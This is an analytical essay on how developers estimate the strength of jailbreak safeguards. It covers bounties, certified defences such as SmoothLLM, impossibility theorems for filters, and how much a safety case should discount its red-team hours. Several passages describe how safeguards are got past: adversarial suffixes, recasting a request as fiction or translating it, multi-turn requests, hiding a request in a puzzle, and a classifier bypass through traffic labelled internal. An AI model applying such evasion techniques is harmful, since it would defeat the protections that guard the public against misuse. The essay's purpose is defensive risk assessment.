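Bounties and markets for attacks involve people the developer did not choose. If somebody sells a working jailbreak for $5,000, an attacker can buy it for that amount, however much the red team spent. An unclaimed bounty is weaker evidence, because hunters stop when the search no longer seems worthwhile. If the bounty is $15,000, a professional who charges $100 an hour and sees a 10% chance of success has reason to spend at most 15 hours searching. Someone who finds an attack may also sell it elsewhere. Herr and colleagues write that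 malicious buyers almost always pay more than the software's maker, sometimes much more. A developer can try to buy attacks on those markets too, as in Clymer and colleagues' example, but sellers may not offer their best attacks to a stranger.

Prices can also go out of date quickly. In Echo's test, a complete search cost $303 with Mythos and $22 with the cheapest model, whose weights anyone can download. A reward that nobody claimed when the work took an expert weeks may be well worth pursuing at that cost.

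## When can a proof replace the estimate?

Every successful attack gives an upper bound on a system's robustness, and a certificate, which is a proof that no attack within a stated set can succeed, gives a lower bound. The true value lies between the two bounds. If they are equal, there is no gap left to estimate for attacks in that set.

### Floor and ceiling on one benchmark

Researchers have usually compared proofs with attack-based estimates on CIFAR-10, the collection of small colour photographs in Madry's second challenge. The attacker may change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a network that kept about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets*,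 proved that a network of a different design classifies 40.06% of the test images correctly under any change up to that size. The more robust of the two networks therefore has a true worst-case accuracy between 40% and 74%.

The range is wide partly because the networks that do best under attack are too large to prove much about, while the ones we can prove more about have a restricted design and classify fewer ordinary pictures correctly.

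On handwritten digits, one network's proven accuracy is higher than another's measured accuracy under attack. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports a network that provably classifies 92.98% of the test digits correctly when each pixel may change by up to 0.3. Under the same limit, Madry's digit network classifies only 88.00% correctly against the best attack submitted to his challenge. A developer who deployed the provable network could ignore any future attack that stays within the limit.

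Rando and colleagues describe robustness to small changes as necessary but not sufficient for security, and point out that even this narrow problem is still unsolved after a decade of research.

### Randomized smoothing

Most proof methods inspect the network's internal calculations, which becomes impractical for large networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, need only the network's answers:

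1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every colour value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Classify each copy and return the most common label, A.
3. From the counts, work out a lower bound pA on the probability of label A and an upper bound pB on the probability of any other label.
4. If pA is larger than pB, certify that the answer stays the same for every image within a distance of

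R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, each measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

The formula works because moving the image also moves the cloud of noisy copies around it, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily if the move is short compared with σ. A move of length d can lower the probability of label A no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ) and raise the runner-up's no higher than Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ). R is the distance at which these two bounds are equal.

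With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(pA) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. An attacker who moves the image by 0.32 can reduce label A to 74% of the copies and raise its rival to 26%. At 0.64 both labels could be at 50%, so the certificate guarantees label A only for moves smaller than that.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a distance of 0.64 allows a change of about 3/255 in every value or 0.64 in a single one. That distance doesn't cover the attacker in the benchmark above, who can change every value by 8/255 and so move the image by 1.74.

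The certificate also contains a small statistical estimate, because nobody knows pA exactly. Suppose all 100,000 noisy copies get label A and the developer accepts a 0.1% risk of error. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, pA is then at least 0.001^(1/100,000), or 0.99993, so R can't exceed about 3.8σ, however robust the network is. More noise increases the possible radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a set of much larger photographs, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certified a correct answer within a distance of 0.5 for 49% of the images.

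The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, so a company also has to classify noisy copies of each input in production. The guarantee is only that the answer won't change, which is of little use if the answer was already wrong.

### Certificates for language models

Certificates for language models usually count changed characters or words, since text has no colour values. SmoothLLM, the earliest of these for jailbreaks, makes N copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and follows the majority of the responses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states the certificate formally for a harmful request followed by an adversarial suffix, a string the attacker appends to get past the refusal. The certificate assumes the suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that it stops working once k or more of its characters change.

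*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds. The success rate of real attacks declines exponentially as more characters change, instead of dropping to zero. The revised certificate assumes only that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε once k characters have changed.

The guarantee depends heavily on ε. Suppose SmoothLLM uses ten copies, at least five of which must resist the attack, and each copy has a 90% chance of having k or more characters changed in the suffix. If ε is zero, the defence holds at least 99.99% of the time. If ε is 0.5, each copy is guaranteed only a 45% chance of resisting, and the guarantee for the whole defence falls to about 50%. The evidence for ε comes from two known kinds of attack, gradient search for suffixes and rewriting the request in ordinary language. A new attack that survives character changes better would have a higher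 ε, so this certificate still depends on the best known attacks.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does not assume that attacks are fragile. The method divides the input into a fixed part, which the attacker can't change, and a changeable part. It then makes many copies of the input, randomly deletes most of the changeable part from each, and combines the responses. The certificate covers every version of a prompt that differs from the original in at most a certain number of places.

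The proof relies on counting. Suppose the changeable part has 100 words, each copy keeps ten of them, and the attacker replaces three. The chance that a copy contains none of the three is

(90 × 89 × 88) / (100 × 99 × 98) = 0.73,

so the attacker can influence at most 27% of the copies. If the model refused more than about 77% of the copies of the original prompt, the majority will still refuse. With seven replaced words the attacker reaches 53% of the copies, and even a unanimous refusal of the original is no longer enough.

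A model that sees ten words out of 100 will often misunderstand the request, so Cheng and colleagues trained theirs to handle missing words. They report that it kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests, compared with 74.3% for methods that change characters. The success rate of gradient-based attacks on a Llama 3 model fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. The 1.2% is a test result against one family of attacks, and a better attack could raise it without contradicting the proof.

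Neither kind of certificate covers the jailbreaks that worry developers most. An attacker can present a request as a scene in a novel, translate it, or spread it over several turns, leaving hardly a word of the original. Limiting the changes to an image is roughly justified, since a picture altered beyond recognition is a different picture, but a person who wants forbidden information has no reason to stay close to any particular wording. A certificate for this attacker would have to cover every way of making the same request, and nobody has defined that set precisely enough to prove anything about it.

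### Reductions move the uncertainty

Cryptographers face attackers who can do anything a computer can do, so a list of allowed changes wouldn't help them. Instead they use reductions, which are proofs that anyone who broke a scheme could use the attack to solve a mathematical problem that people believe is hard. For example, a guest on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever said that breaking Kyber, a lattice-based encryption scheme, would solve a problem called module learning with errors (Module-LWE).

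Suppose the reduction turns any attack of cost C into a solution of the problem that costs at most L × C. If W* is the least work that can solve the problem, then

C* ≥ W* / L.

If W* = 2^140 and L = 2^20, no attack on the scheme can take fewer than 2^120 steps. Tests can't provide a lower bound like this, but the bound depends on W*, which nobody knows. We know only how much work the best known method needs, so the 120 bits are as uncertain as any other security level. If somebody solved the problem in 2^100 steps, the guarantee would fall to 80 bits, even if nobody had attacked the scheme itself.

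A proof may depend on several assumptions. The security proof for Dilithium, a lattice-based signature scheme, assumes that two lattice problems are hard and treats a hash function as though its output were perfectly random.

A reduction is still useful, because analysts can concentrate on one problem instead of every scheme built on it. It also rules out attacks that exploit the details of a scheme without solving the underlying problem. SIKE had no reduction to the general form of its underlying problem, and the attack that broke it used extra information that SIKE's users sent each other, leaving the general problem unbroken.

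### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In 2026, one of the most widely used assumptions of this kind, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), turned out to be false. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced it in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every choice takes about 2^n steps. ETH stated that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps, so better algorithms might lower the constant in the exponent, but never to zero.

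On October 26, 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that the hypothesis is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of the new algorithm as roughly

2^(O(n × log log n / √(log n))),

where the O hides a constant factor. A computer-checked proof establishes a slightly weaker bound that is still enough to refute ETH. Anthropic soon released a paper of its own, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports that a simpler refutation existed a month later.

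The number multiplying n in the exponent now shrinks toward zero as n grows, but very slowly. If we use base-2 logarithms and ignore the hidden constant, it is 0.97 for a million variables and 0.66 for 2^100. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates from OpenAI's own settings that the algorithm simply tries every possibility when there are fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses (the conditions in the list). No computer could store an input large enough to benefit from the faster method.

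Hundreds of results had the form "if ETH is true, this problem takes at least a certain amount of time". Those lower bounds have lost their support, but Computational Complexity points out that they may still be true. For example, the new algorithm does not give a faster way to solve the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many extra variables.

Structured lattices are more vulnerable. CIRG mentions slightly subexponential attacks on them that use the refutation and run on ordinary computers, separate from Anthropic's quantum attack. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote with a lot of prompting from the cryptographer Nigel Smart, derives such an attack by translating a lattice problem into a network of yes-or-no constraints. The network grows only in proportion to the problem,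 so the speedup carries over to the lattice problem. The result depends on a theorem from the ETH work and on how much random error the scheme adds, and according to the document, the attack isn't practical.

Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, lists the American standards that depend on structured lattices. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the standard versions of Kyber and Dilithium, rest on Module-LWE, and FN-DSA rests on a related problem called NTRU. The most practical attacks on these standards ignore the structure, so the ETH result does not reduce their bits of security today. It does undermine the reason for expecting larger lattices to become exponentially harder to break. Cryptographers had believed in ETH for 27 years because nobody could find a faster algorithm, which is the same kind of evidence a red team provides when it finds no attack.

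### Proofs that a defence must fail

Nobody has a reduction showing that a jailbreak would solve some famously hard problem. Several theorems instead show that certain kinds of safeguard can't stop every attack.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) considers filters that judge what a text means. A model that follows instructions can in principle run any program, and no algorithm can decide for all programs what they will output, so no such filter can be right in every case. This result doesn't rule out a filter that blocks anything it can't interpret, though that filter would turn away some legitimate customers. The paper also argues that an attacker can ask for harmless pieces and assemble them into something harmful, which no filter could prevent by judging each answer separately.

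*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) covers filters that may make mistakes but have limited computing power. It proves that for some models, an attacker can easily construct harmful prompts that no efficient filter can tell from harmless ones. The model has more computing power than the filter, so the prompt can hide the request in a puzzle that only the model has time to solve. This theorem depends on cryptographic assumptions too. If they failed as ETH did, the theorem would lose its support, but filters would not improve. The theorem proves only that such models exist, so a particular commercial model may or may not be one of them. It would not apply if a company gave the filter as much computing power as the model, or let it read the model's internal activity, but the company would have to pay for that.

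Training the model to refuse also has a limit. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2023) treats a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part, and the prompt as evidence about which part is producing the text. If the bad part has any weight, a long enough prompt can bring it out. Suppose its weight is one in a million and each sentence of the prompt is ten times as likely to come from the bad part as from the good one. Six sentences make the odds even, and eight raise the chance of bad behaviour to 99%. If training reduced the weight another thousandfold, the attacker would need three more sentences.

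The theorem assumes that the two parts remain distinct and that the attacker can write as much as necessary. It doesn't cover separate classifiers or account bans, so it doesn't show that a whole system must fail. It also doesn't apply if the probability of the behaviour is exactly zero.

### If the model cannot do the task

Rando and colleagues mention the view that preventing jailbreaks may be simpler than defending image classifiers against altered images. A classifier has to give the right answer in every context, whereas a developer worried about misuse only has to prevent certain behaviour, whatever the context. The surest way to prevent that behaviour is for the model to lack the ability to produce it.

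An argument from inability relies on the bound that tests of a helpful-only model provide:

harm with any jailbreak ≤ harm with no safeguards and the best possible use of the model.

If the right-hand side is acceptable, the effort a jailbreak takes no longer matters, nor does the gap in estimating it. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out such an argument for hacking. The developer lists the ways a model could cause harm, derives test tasks from them, specifies the test conditions, and argues from the model's poor results that it lacks a dangerous ability.

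The inequality is nearly as certain as a theorem, but its right-hand side still has to be estimated. The developer now has to ask whether some untried training method, tool or prompt would make the model perform better, rather than whether some untried prompt would get past the safeguards. Performance is often easier to investigate because testers can train the model on the task and score it automatically, without safeguards in their way.

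Failing to find a better method matters most when a task has many steps. Suppose a harmful project has eight stages, all of which must succeed, and the model completes each one 70% of the time in tests. It would complete the project about 6% of the time. If a better method raised its success at each stage to 90%, it would complete the project about 43% of the time.

The test also has to match the threat model. If attackers can download the weights, the testers must train the model further, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If attackers can only type prompts, testing the model without its safeguards may be stricter than necessary, and a model that fails could still be safe to sell.

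Only developers whose models are weak at the task in question can use the argument, and they have to make it again for each more capable model. The company in Clymer and colleagues' example can't use it because its assistant already has the dangerous knowledge, so its case depends on how hard the safeguards are to beat.

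## How much should a safety case discount its red-team results?

Whether a company's assistant is safe to sell depends on how many hours a red team needed to break it, how many people would try to misuse it, how long they would keep trying, and how much damage a success would do. Clymer and colleagues combine these quantities into an estimate of expected harm per year. Discounting the red team's hours to account for the gap changes only one input, but it can change the estimate by a much larger proportion than it changes the hours.

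### From testers' hours to expected harm

The developer starts with a list of harmful requests. Experts on the threat choose requests from every stage of the attacker's project, in roughly the proportions a real attacker would need. The people who build the safeguards don't see the list, because they might otherwise tune the safeguards to it.

Testers may take the requests in any order and word them as they like. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the same assistant without safeguards. This gives each tester a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent. Real account bans would interrupt the work, so the developer instead tells testers when they would have been banned and adds hours to their total. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account, and experts adjust for illegal methods that the team can't try. The developer then combines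 the curves into E(r), the time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards.

Experts also estimate how long attackers are willing to persist. Expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) × f(t) dt,

where a is the expected number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a success, p(t) is the chance that an attempt lasting t hours succeeds, and f(t) is the probability density of attackers' persistence.

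The chance of success has three versions: p_none if the company releases no assistant, p_pre with an assistant that has no safeguards, and p_post with the safeguarded assistant. The harm that the company adds is R_post − R_none, where

R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) × f(t) dt.

In the paper, this last formula contains p_pre, which conflicts with the paper's definitions and is presumably a slip. As printed, the formula would make the added harm zero or negative for every assistant, because safeguards can only slow an attacker down.

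The red team's results enter through p_post:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q),

where Q is the number of requests an attacker would make per hour without safeguards. Suppose an unguarded assistant would give an attacker a 10% chance of success after 200 hours and 60 requests. If the red team needed 300 hours to get 60 requests past the safeguards, the attacker now reaches 10% only after 500 hours. The safeguards reduce harm because fewer people persist for 500 hours than for 200.

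The model makes several simplifying assumptions, including that time is the only resource whose use the assistant affects and that safeguards don't change which requests attackers make. Clymer and colleagues say that some of these assumptions are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative.

### Premises that need a small gap

The formula does not account for attackers who do better than the red team. Clymer and colleagues instead require the developer to argue that the tests were conservative, and several premises of that argument hold only if the gap between the red team and those attackers is small.

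| Premise | What could make it fail |
|---|---|
| Red team members are more competent on average than individual novices | A few attackers are much more efficient than the average |
| The request list represents what attackers need | Attackers succeed with other requests that are easier to get answered |
| The tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones | Some customers or channels get weaker protection |
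| The estimated cost of account bans is conservative | Criminals get new accounts more cheaply than the experts assumed |
| Attempts are independent of each other | One published jailbreak helps many attackers at once |
| The estimate covers the coming month | A new attack method appears |

The premise about competence matters most. The developer supports it by hiring testers with a record of beating safeguards, paying them well for success and giving them no shares in the company. This is good reason to expect a tester to outperform a typical novice, but the attackers who cause harm are not typical, since most people who would need hundreds of hours to break the safeguards give up.

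A developer's own testers may also not be the strongest available. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the company's August 2026 report, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute seems much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. Davies said in his talk that the institute's team had succeeded against every leading model it tested. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes the goal of making its internal red team better at finding potential jailbreaks than all its bounty participants combined. None of these comparisons involves novices, but they matter if a novice can get a jailbreak from a stronger group.

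The premise about deployed safeguards has already failed once. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes eleven months in which contractors' conversations with Anthropic's models bypassed the biology classifiers. According to Mowshowitz, this affected roughly 50,000 people and happened because the traffic was labeled "internal use". Testing the classifiers would not have revealed the bypass.

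### Where the discount enters

Suppose a real attacker gets past the safeguards g times as fast as the red team. For the worst-case adversary, g is the gap itself, while for a typical novice it may be below 1. The discount replaces E(r) with E(r)/g and leaves the rest of the attacker's work unchanged. In the example above, an attacker with g = 10 would reach a 10% chance of success after 230 hours instead of 500.

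Suppose, for simplicity, that only the time spent on the safeguards matters, and that attackers' persistence follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 100 hours. The share of attackers who persist for at least t hours is e^(−t/100). If the red team needed 300 hours, about 5% of attackers (e^(−3)) would persist that long. The weights in the table are invented. They represent how likely the developer thinks each value of g is.

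| g | Hours needed | Share who persist long enough | Weight | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 5% | 50% | 2.5 points |
| 2 | 150 | 22% | 30% | 6.7 points |
| 5 | 60 | 55% | 15% | 8.2 points |
| 10 | 30 | 74% | 5% | 3.7 points |

The expected share of attempts that succeed is 21%, more than four times the estimate without a discount. With 20 attempts a year, about four would succeed instead of one.

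The most likely value of g is 1, and a developer who used only that value would report 5%. But Clymer and colleagues' top-level claim limits expected harm, so every possible value counts in proportion to its probability and the harm that would follow. The values 5 and 10 have a combined probability of only 20% but contribute more than half of the expected share. The possibility that attackers are less efficient than the red team does little to offset this. Moving 20 percentage points of probability from a g of 1 to a g of 0.5, which means attackers are half as efficient as the red team, would lower the expected share only from 21% to 20%.

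The developer has to average the shares, not the values of g. Putting the average g of 2.35 into the formula gives 28%, which is too high. A single factor of about 1.9 gives the right answer here, but the factor would be different for another system.

The discount matters more when safeguards are better. The next table uses the same weights for g and compares the exponential distribution with one in which a few attackers are extremely persistent. The second distribution also has a mean of 100 hours, but the share of attackers who persist for at least t hours is 1/(1 + t/100)².

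| Red team's time | Exponential, no discount | Exponential, with discount | Persistent few, no discount | Persistent few, with discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 37% | 53% | 25% | 40% |
| 300 hours | 5.0% | 21% | 6.3% | 17% |
| 1,000 hours | 0.0045% | 4.1% | 0.83% | 4.2% |

Under the exponential distribution, raising the red team's time from 300 hours to 1,000 appears to cut the risk by a factor of about 1,100, but with the discount it cuts the risk by a factor of five. At 1,000 hours, the two undiscounted estimates differ by a factor of about 180, but the discounted ones are almost the same, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from attackers who don't need 1,000 hours.

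This is also why the premise about average competence is too weak. Suppose the red team needs 1,000 hours, 95% of novices are half as efficient as the red team, and 5% are ten times as efficient because they have bought a jailbreak or know an expert. The red team is still slightly better than the average novice, as the premise requires. But 1.8% of attackers succeed, about 400 times the estimate of 0.0045%.

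The weights can mean either that attackers differ from each other or that one value applies to all of them and the developer doesn't know what it is. The expected share of attackers who get through is the same in both cases, but the possible outcomes differ. If one value applies to all attackers, there is a 5% chance that three quarters of them get through. A developer who wanted to state a limit with 95% confidence would then have to report 55% rather than 21%.

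### Ways to choose the factor

The simplest method is a fixed multiple, such as dividing the red team's hours by three. Schneier's rule for the number of rounds in a cipher is similar. Anyone can check a fixed multiple, and if a regulator sets it before the tests, the developer can't adjust it to get the desired result. But the same discount applies to an afternoon's testing by two employees as to months of work by specialists. It also fits some systems better than others. In the exponential model, dividing by three gives 37% for the 300-hour system, well above the averaged estimate of 21%, but 3.6% for the 1,000-hour system, slightly below the averaged 4.1%.

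A discount factor taken from past re-evaluations reflects errors that people made, but it depends heavily on which re-evaluation is used. Correction factors from broken defences ranged from 1.18 to more than 1,000, and they apply to the odds of success, not to hours. FAR.AI's comparison of experts with random search suits the model better because it measures tries, of which the experts needed 12 and 26 times fewer. But a red team of experts already has that advantage. The most relevant record would come from later attacks on frozen copies of the developer's own systems.

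Experts can account for changes that have no record yet, such as a new AI model that attackers can use. One way to collect their judgements is the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, read each other's reasons and revise. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version in which language models play the experts, so that outsiders can repeat the exercise and read the reasoning. Repeating it tests whether the estimate is stable but not whether it is right, and models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes.

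An estimate also becomes very uncertain when a developer multiplies several judgements to produce it. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic estimated the risk from new kinds of biological weapon in three steps. It put the chance that a given group tries to build one at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that somebody then uses the weapon at 5–20% per decade. The resulting estimates ran from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, a factor of 400. Mowshowitz thinks that several inputs are too low and that, with a model this uncertain, even the top of the range may not be cautious enough.

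A forecast fitted to results from weaker attackers or fewer attempts makes the most use of the red team's data, and it can give a distribution for g instead of a single number. But its predictions beyond the range of that data depend on the assumed shape of the curve.

A developer can publish its prediction and check it later, whatever method it used. In 2025 Anthropic predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. According to its February 2026 *Risk Report*, the company knew of no such jailbreak in the previous six months or more, although fixing those it had found privately took longer than it had hoped. It had also found none for sale, but acknowledged that its investigators might have failed to get into the places where people sell them.

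These methods work best together. A developer could take its starting weights from re-tests of similar systems, use expert judgement to adjust for what has changed since, and accept a fixed minimum discount set by someone else. The minimum would prevent the developer from arguing the factor down to 1 (no discount) after an expensive red team finds nothing. How much that result counts depends on how often the same team breaks systems known to be weak.

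### Overlapping corrections and shared failures

Corrections to red-team results often overlap. Suppose a developer applies a factor of 12 for expert skill, 5 for better AI tools and 4 for extra time, and multiplies them to get 240. If the red team already consisted of experts, the factor of 12 is unnecessary. Better tools help mostly by saving time, so the 5 and the 4 may be partly the same correction. The developer can avoid this double-counting by relaxing one condition at a time, as with the four sources of the gap.

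A red team's figure sometimes already includes part of the discount. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the company's public demonstration, in which 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question and four of them answered all eight. Each of the four needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and they averaged 50. That average excludes the time spent by the 335 who failed, so it describes attackers as able as the best 1% of the 339, not typical ones. Dividing it by another factor for exceptional skill would count that skill twice.

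Multiplying the safeguards' miss rates understates the risk if they tend to miss the same attacks. If the input classifier, the output classifier and the account bans each miss 10% of attacks, multiplying gives a combined miss rate of 0.1%. But if one attack in twenty has a disguise that gets past all three, at least 5% get through. Such overlap is plausible in Clymer and colleagues' example, where the classifiers also log the suspicious incidents, so an attack they miss leaves no record that could lead to a ban.

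The same problem affects arguments about other risks. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists the open objections to a safety case for a company called RobotCorp. One of the most serious is that four properties can be "jointly sufficient" for safety only if they have no shared way of failing. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025), Anthropic's Samuel Bowman says the company had hoped to give three largely independent arguments that its model would not commit sabotage. None was strong enough by itself, so the team used a few dozen smaller claims to argue against nine specific routes to harm.

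### What developers do in practice

Anthropic and OpenAI both allow for error in their estimates of what a model can do. An early version of Anthropic's policy called for a safety buffer, so that its tests would give warning before the company scaled a model up by another factor of six. Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026) still includes an October 2024 acknowledgment that its techniques couldn't give confident predictions for such a buffer and that it had relied on rough ones. By 2025 the company was allowing for error less precisely. It applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons, although it had not shown that the model would.

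OpenAI has done something similar. Bloomberg's *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (Coulton, 2025) reported that the company was assuming its new models could pose that level of risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 forbids deploying a model with High capability until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A group of senior staff advises on which safeguards are enough, but OpenAI's leadership can reject the advice. In May 2026, OpenAI still called this framework the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026), but in August eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its safety rules.

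These buffers help determine when a model needs safeguards, but not how much to discount the evidence that the safeguards work. For the discount, Anthropic relies mainly on stated assumptions about attackers. In its 2025 report, the company aimed to put significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm. It declined to set a numerical target for robustness because it saw no solid statistics on which to base one. It assumed that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it concentrated on universal jailbreaks. Anthropic keeps this assumption in its February 2026 report and says it would have less confidence in its safeguards if a short conversation turned out to be enough.

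The 50-hour average from the demonstration is fairly short if attackers have months. In the exponential model above, 61% of attackers would persist for 50 hours. Real attackers wouldn't have the automatic grader that helped the contestants, and Anthropic found that the contestants' jailbreaks usually produced less detailed answers than an unguarded model would give. But it also warned that its production classifiers were smaller than those in the demonstration and might be less robust.

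Anthropic also gives some testers advantages that real attackers lack. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says that government red teams could see the classifiers' scores. This access lowers g, possibly below 1, but nobody has published by how much. The 2026 policy calls for a "strong argument" that safeguards are hard to bypass reliably, and adds that Anthropic can't make guarantees against attackers who keep adapting.

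Anthropic states its risk conclusions mostly in words rather than numbers. In February 2026 it rated its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". Mowshowitz reports that the August rating for biological risk was low but not negligible. Readers can't tell from this wording whether the company averaged over stronger attackers or described the most likely case. But Anthropic did give increased uncertainty as its reason for describing the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low rather than very low" when it released Claude Fable 5.1. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) notes that the August report treats misalignment more formally than it does weapons.

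### Confidence in the whole argument

A discount for the gap accounts for only one source of doubt about a safety case. Barrett and colleagues study how doubts about separate claims combine, using part of an argument that a model lacks the ability to help with cyberattacks. That part has seven components, all of which the conclusion needs. For 95% confidence in the conclusion, confidence in each component must be about 99.3%, since 0.993^7 ≈ 0.95. If confidence in each component were 95%, confidence in the conclusion would be only about 70%.

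Multiplying in this way assumes the components are independent. A more cautious method adds the doubts, so seven doubts of 5% leave at least 65% confidence however the components depend on each other. Barrett and colleagues expect 99.3% to be very hard to reach for claims about future events, and a full safety case has many more than seven components. They suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might help. If two independent arguments are each 80% likely to be sound, the chance that both fail is 4%. But if they share a premise with a 10% chance of being false, that chance is at least 10%.

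Low confidence matters because the risk may be much higher if the argument is wrong. Suppose a safety case puts the annual chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, and its authors are 95% sure of the argument. If the chance would be 1 in 100 should the argument fail, the overall chance is

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0006,

about six times the stated figure. To keep the overall chance below 2 in 10,000, they would need about 99% confidence. The RobotCorp case has a target of 1 in 10,000, and its reviewers list as an open objection that it has neither a derivation of the number nor an assessment of confidence. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) likewise found no analysis of the confidence needed in its claims, and recommends that reviewers ask developers for one, or at least for a list of the weakest parts.

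Assessors can also express such doubts without using ordinary probability. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) lists several alternatives, including Dempster–Shafer belief functions, which let an assessor leave part of their belief uncommitted. But *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate numerical measures of confidence to create an illusion of rigour. Barrett and colleagues also found it hard to produce credible numbers, though they thought that estimating them improved the safety case.

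If the developer's risk model already averages over the gap g, lowering confidence in the argument because attackers may be better than the red team would count the same doubt twice. Barrett and colleagues cite advice from the creators of the method they use that a probability the case exists to establish should be part of the argument. That advice applies to the gap, so the separate confidence figure is left for other doubts, such as whether the threat model is wrong or a safeguard was accidentally left off.

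### The objection that caution cries wolf

Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations "risk 'crying wolf'" and burden companies unnecessarily, and they call for reliable methods that don't depend on heavy caution. The problem is worst when each expert privately adds a safety margin. If six people each double an input to be safe, and the risk is proportional to each input, the final estimate is 64 times too high. An assistant whose real risk was one fiftieth of the limit would fail. After a few such results, managers have reason to ignore the next one.

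This is a good argument against stacking worst cases, but not against averaging over the gap. Suppose each of the six inputs is equally likely to be half or double its best estimate, independently of the others. The average multiplier is 1.25 per input and 1.25^6, or 3.8, for all six. The developer then reports a risk 3.8 times what the best estimates imply, instead of the 64 times that comes from doubling every input. This requires everyone to give an honest best estimate and a range, so that the allowance for error is added only once, at the end.

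More work can also make the estimate less cautious. In Clymer and colleagues' main example, testers may choose the easiest requests first, whereas a real attacker needs answers in the order the project requires. The developer could study that order and make testers follow it. Testers can also keep submitting answers, subject to a rate limit, and see each score. A more realistic test would hide the scores and penalise wrong submissions, because an attacker who follows bad instructions loses time. These changes make the measured time longer and more realistic, but they remove conditions that favoured the attacker, so the developer would also have to revise the weights on g.

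The discounted estimate still may not justify stronger safeguards, because these have drawbacks too. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that blocking every use related to new kinds of biological weapon could seriously slow beneficial research in the life sciences, and that it was unclear whether any way of reducing the risk to a very low level would be worth the harm to society. A developer who decides that stronger safeguards aren't worth their drawbacks can argue openly for a higher limit on acceptable risk, which outsiders can dispute more easily than a small value of g among the inputs.

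## What can a developer do if the gap cannot be bounded?

A developer that can't defend any discount can assume that its safeguards will fail one day and work out how much harm would follow before it could react. The safety case then depends less on how good the attackers are and more on things the developer can measure and practise, such as how quickly its staff can notice a jailbreak and fix the safeguards or withdraw the model.

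### A simulated failure

Clymer and colleagues include such a failure in their safety case. Their misuse risk model supplies two curves for an attacker's chance of success over time, one with safeguards and one without. They then simulate a sudden failure:

1. Start the attempts at random times, so that some are new and others well advanced when the failure comes.
2. Choose a date on which a universal jailbreak becomes available to every attacker.
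3. Until that date, move each attempt along the slower curve, the one with safeguards.
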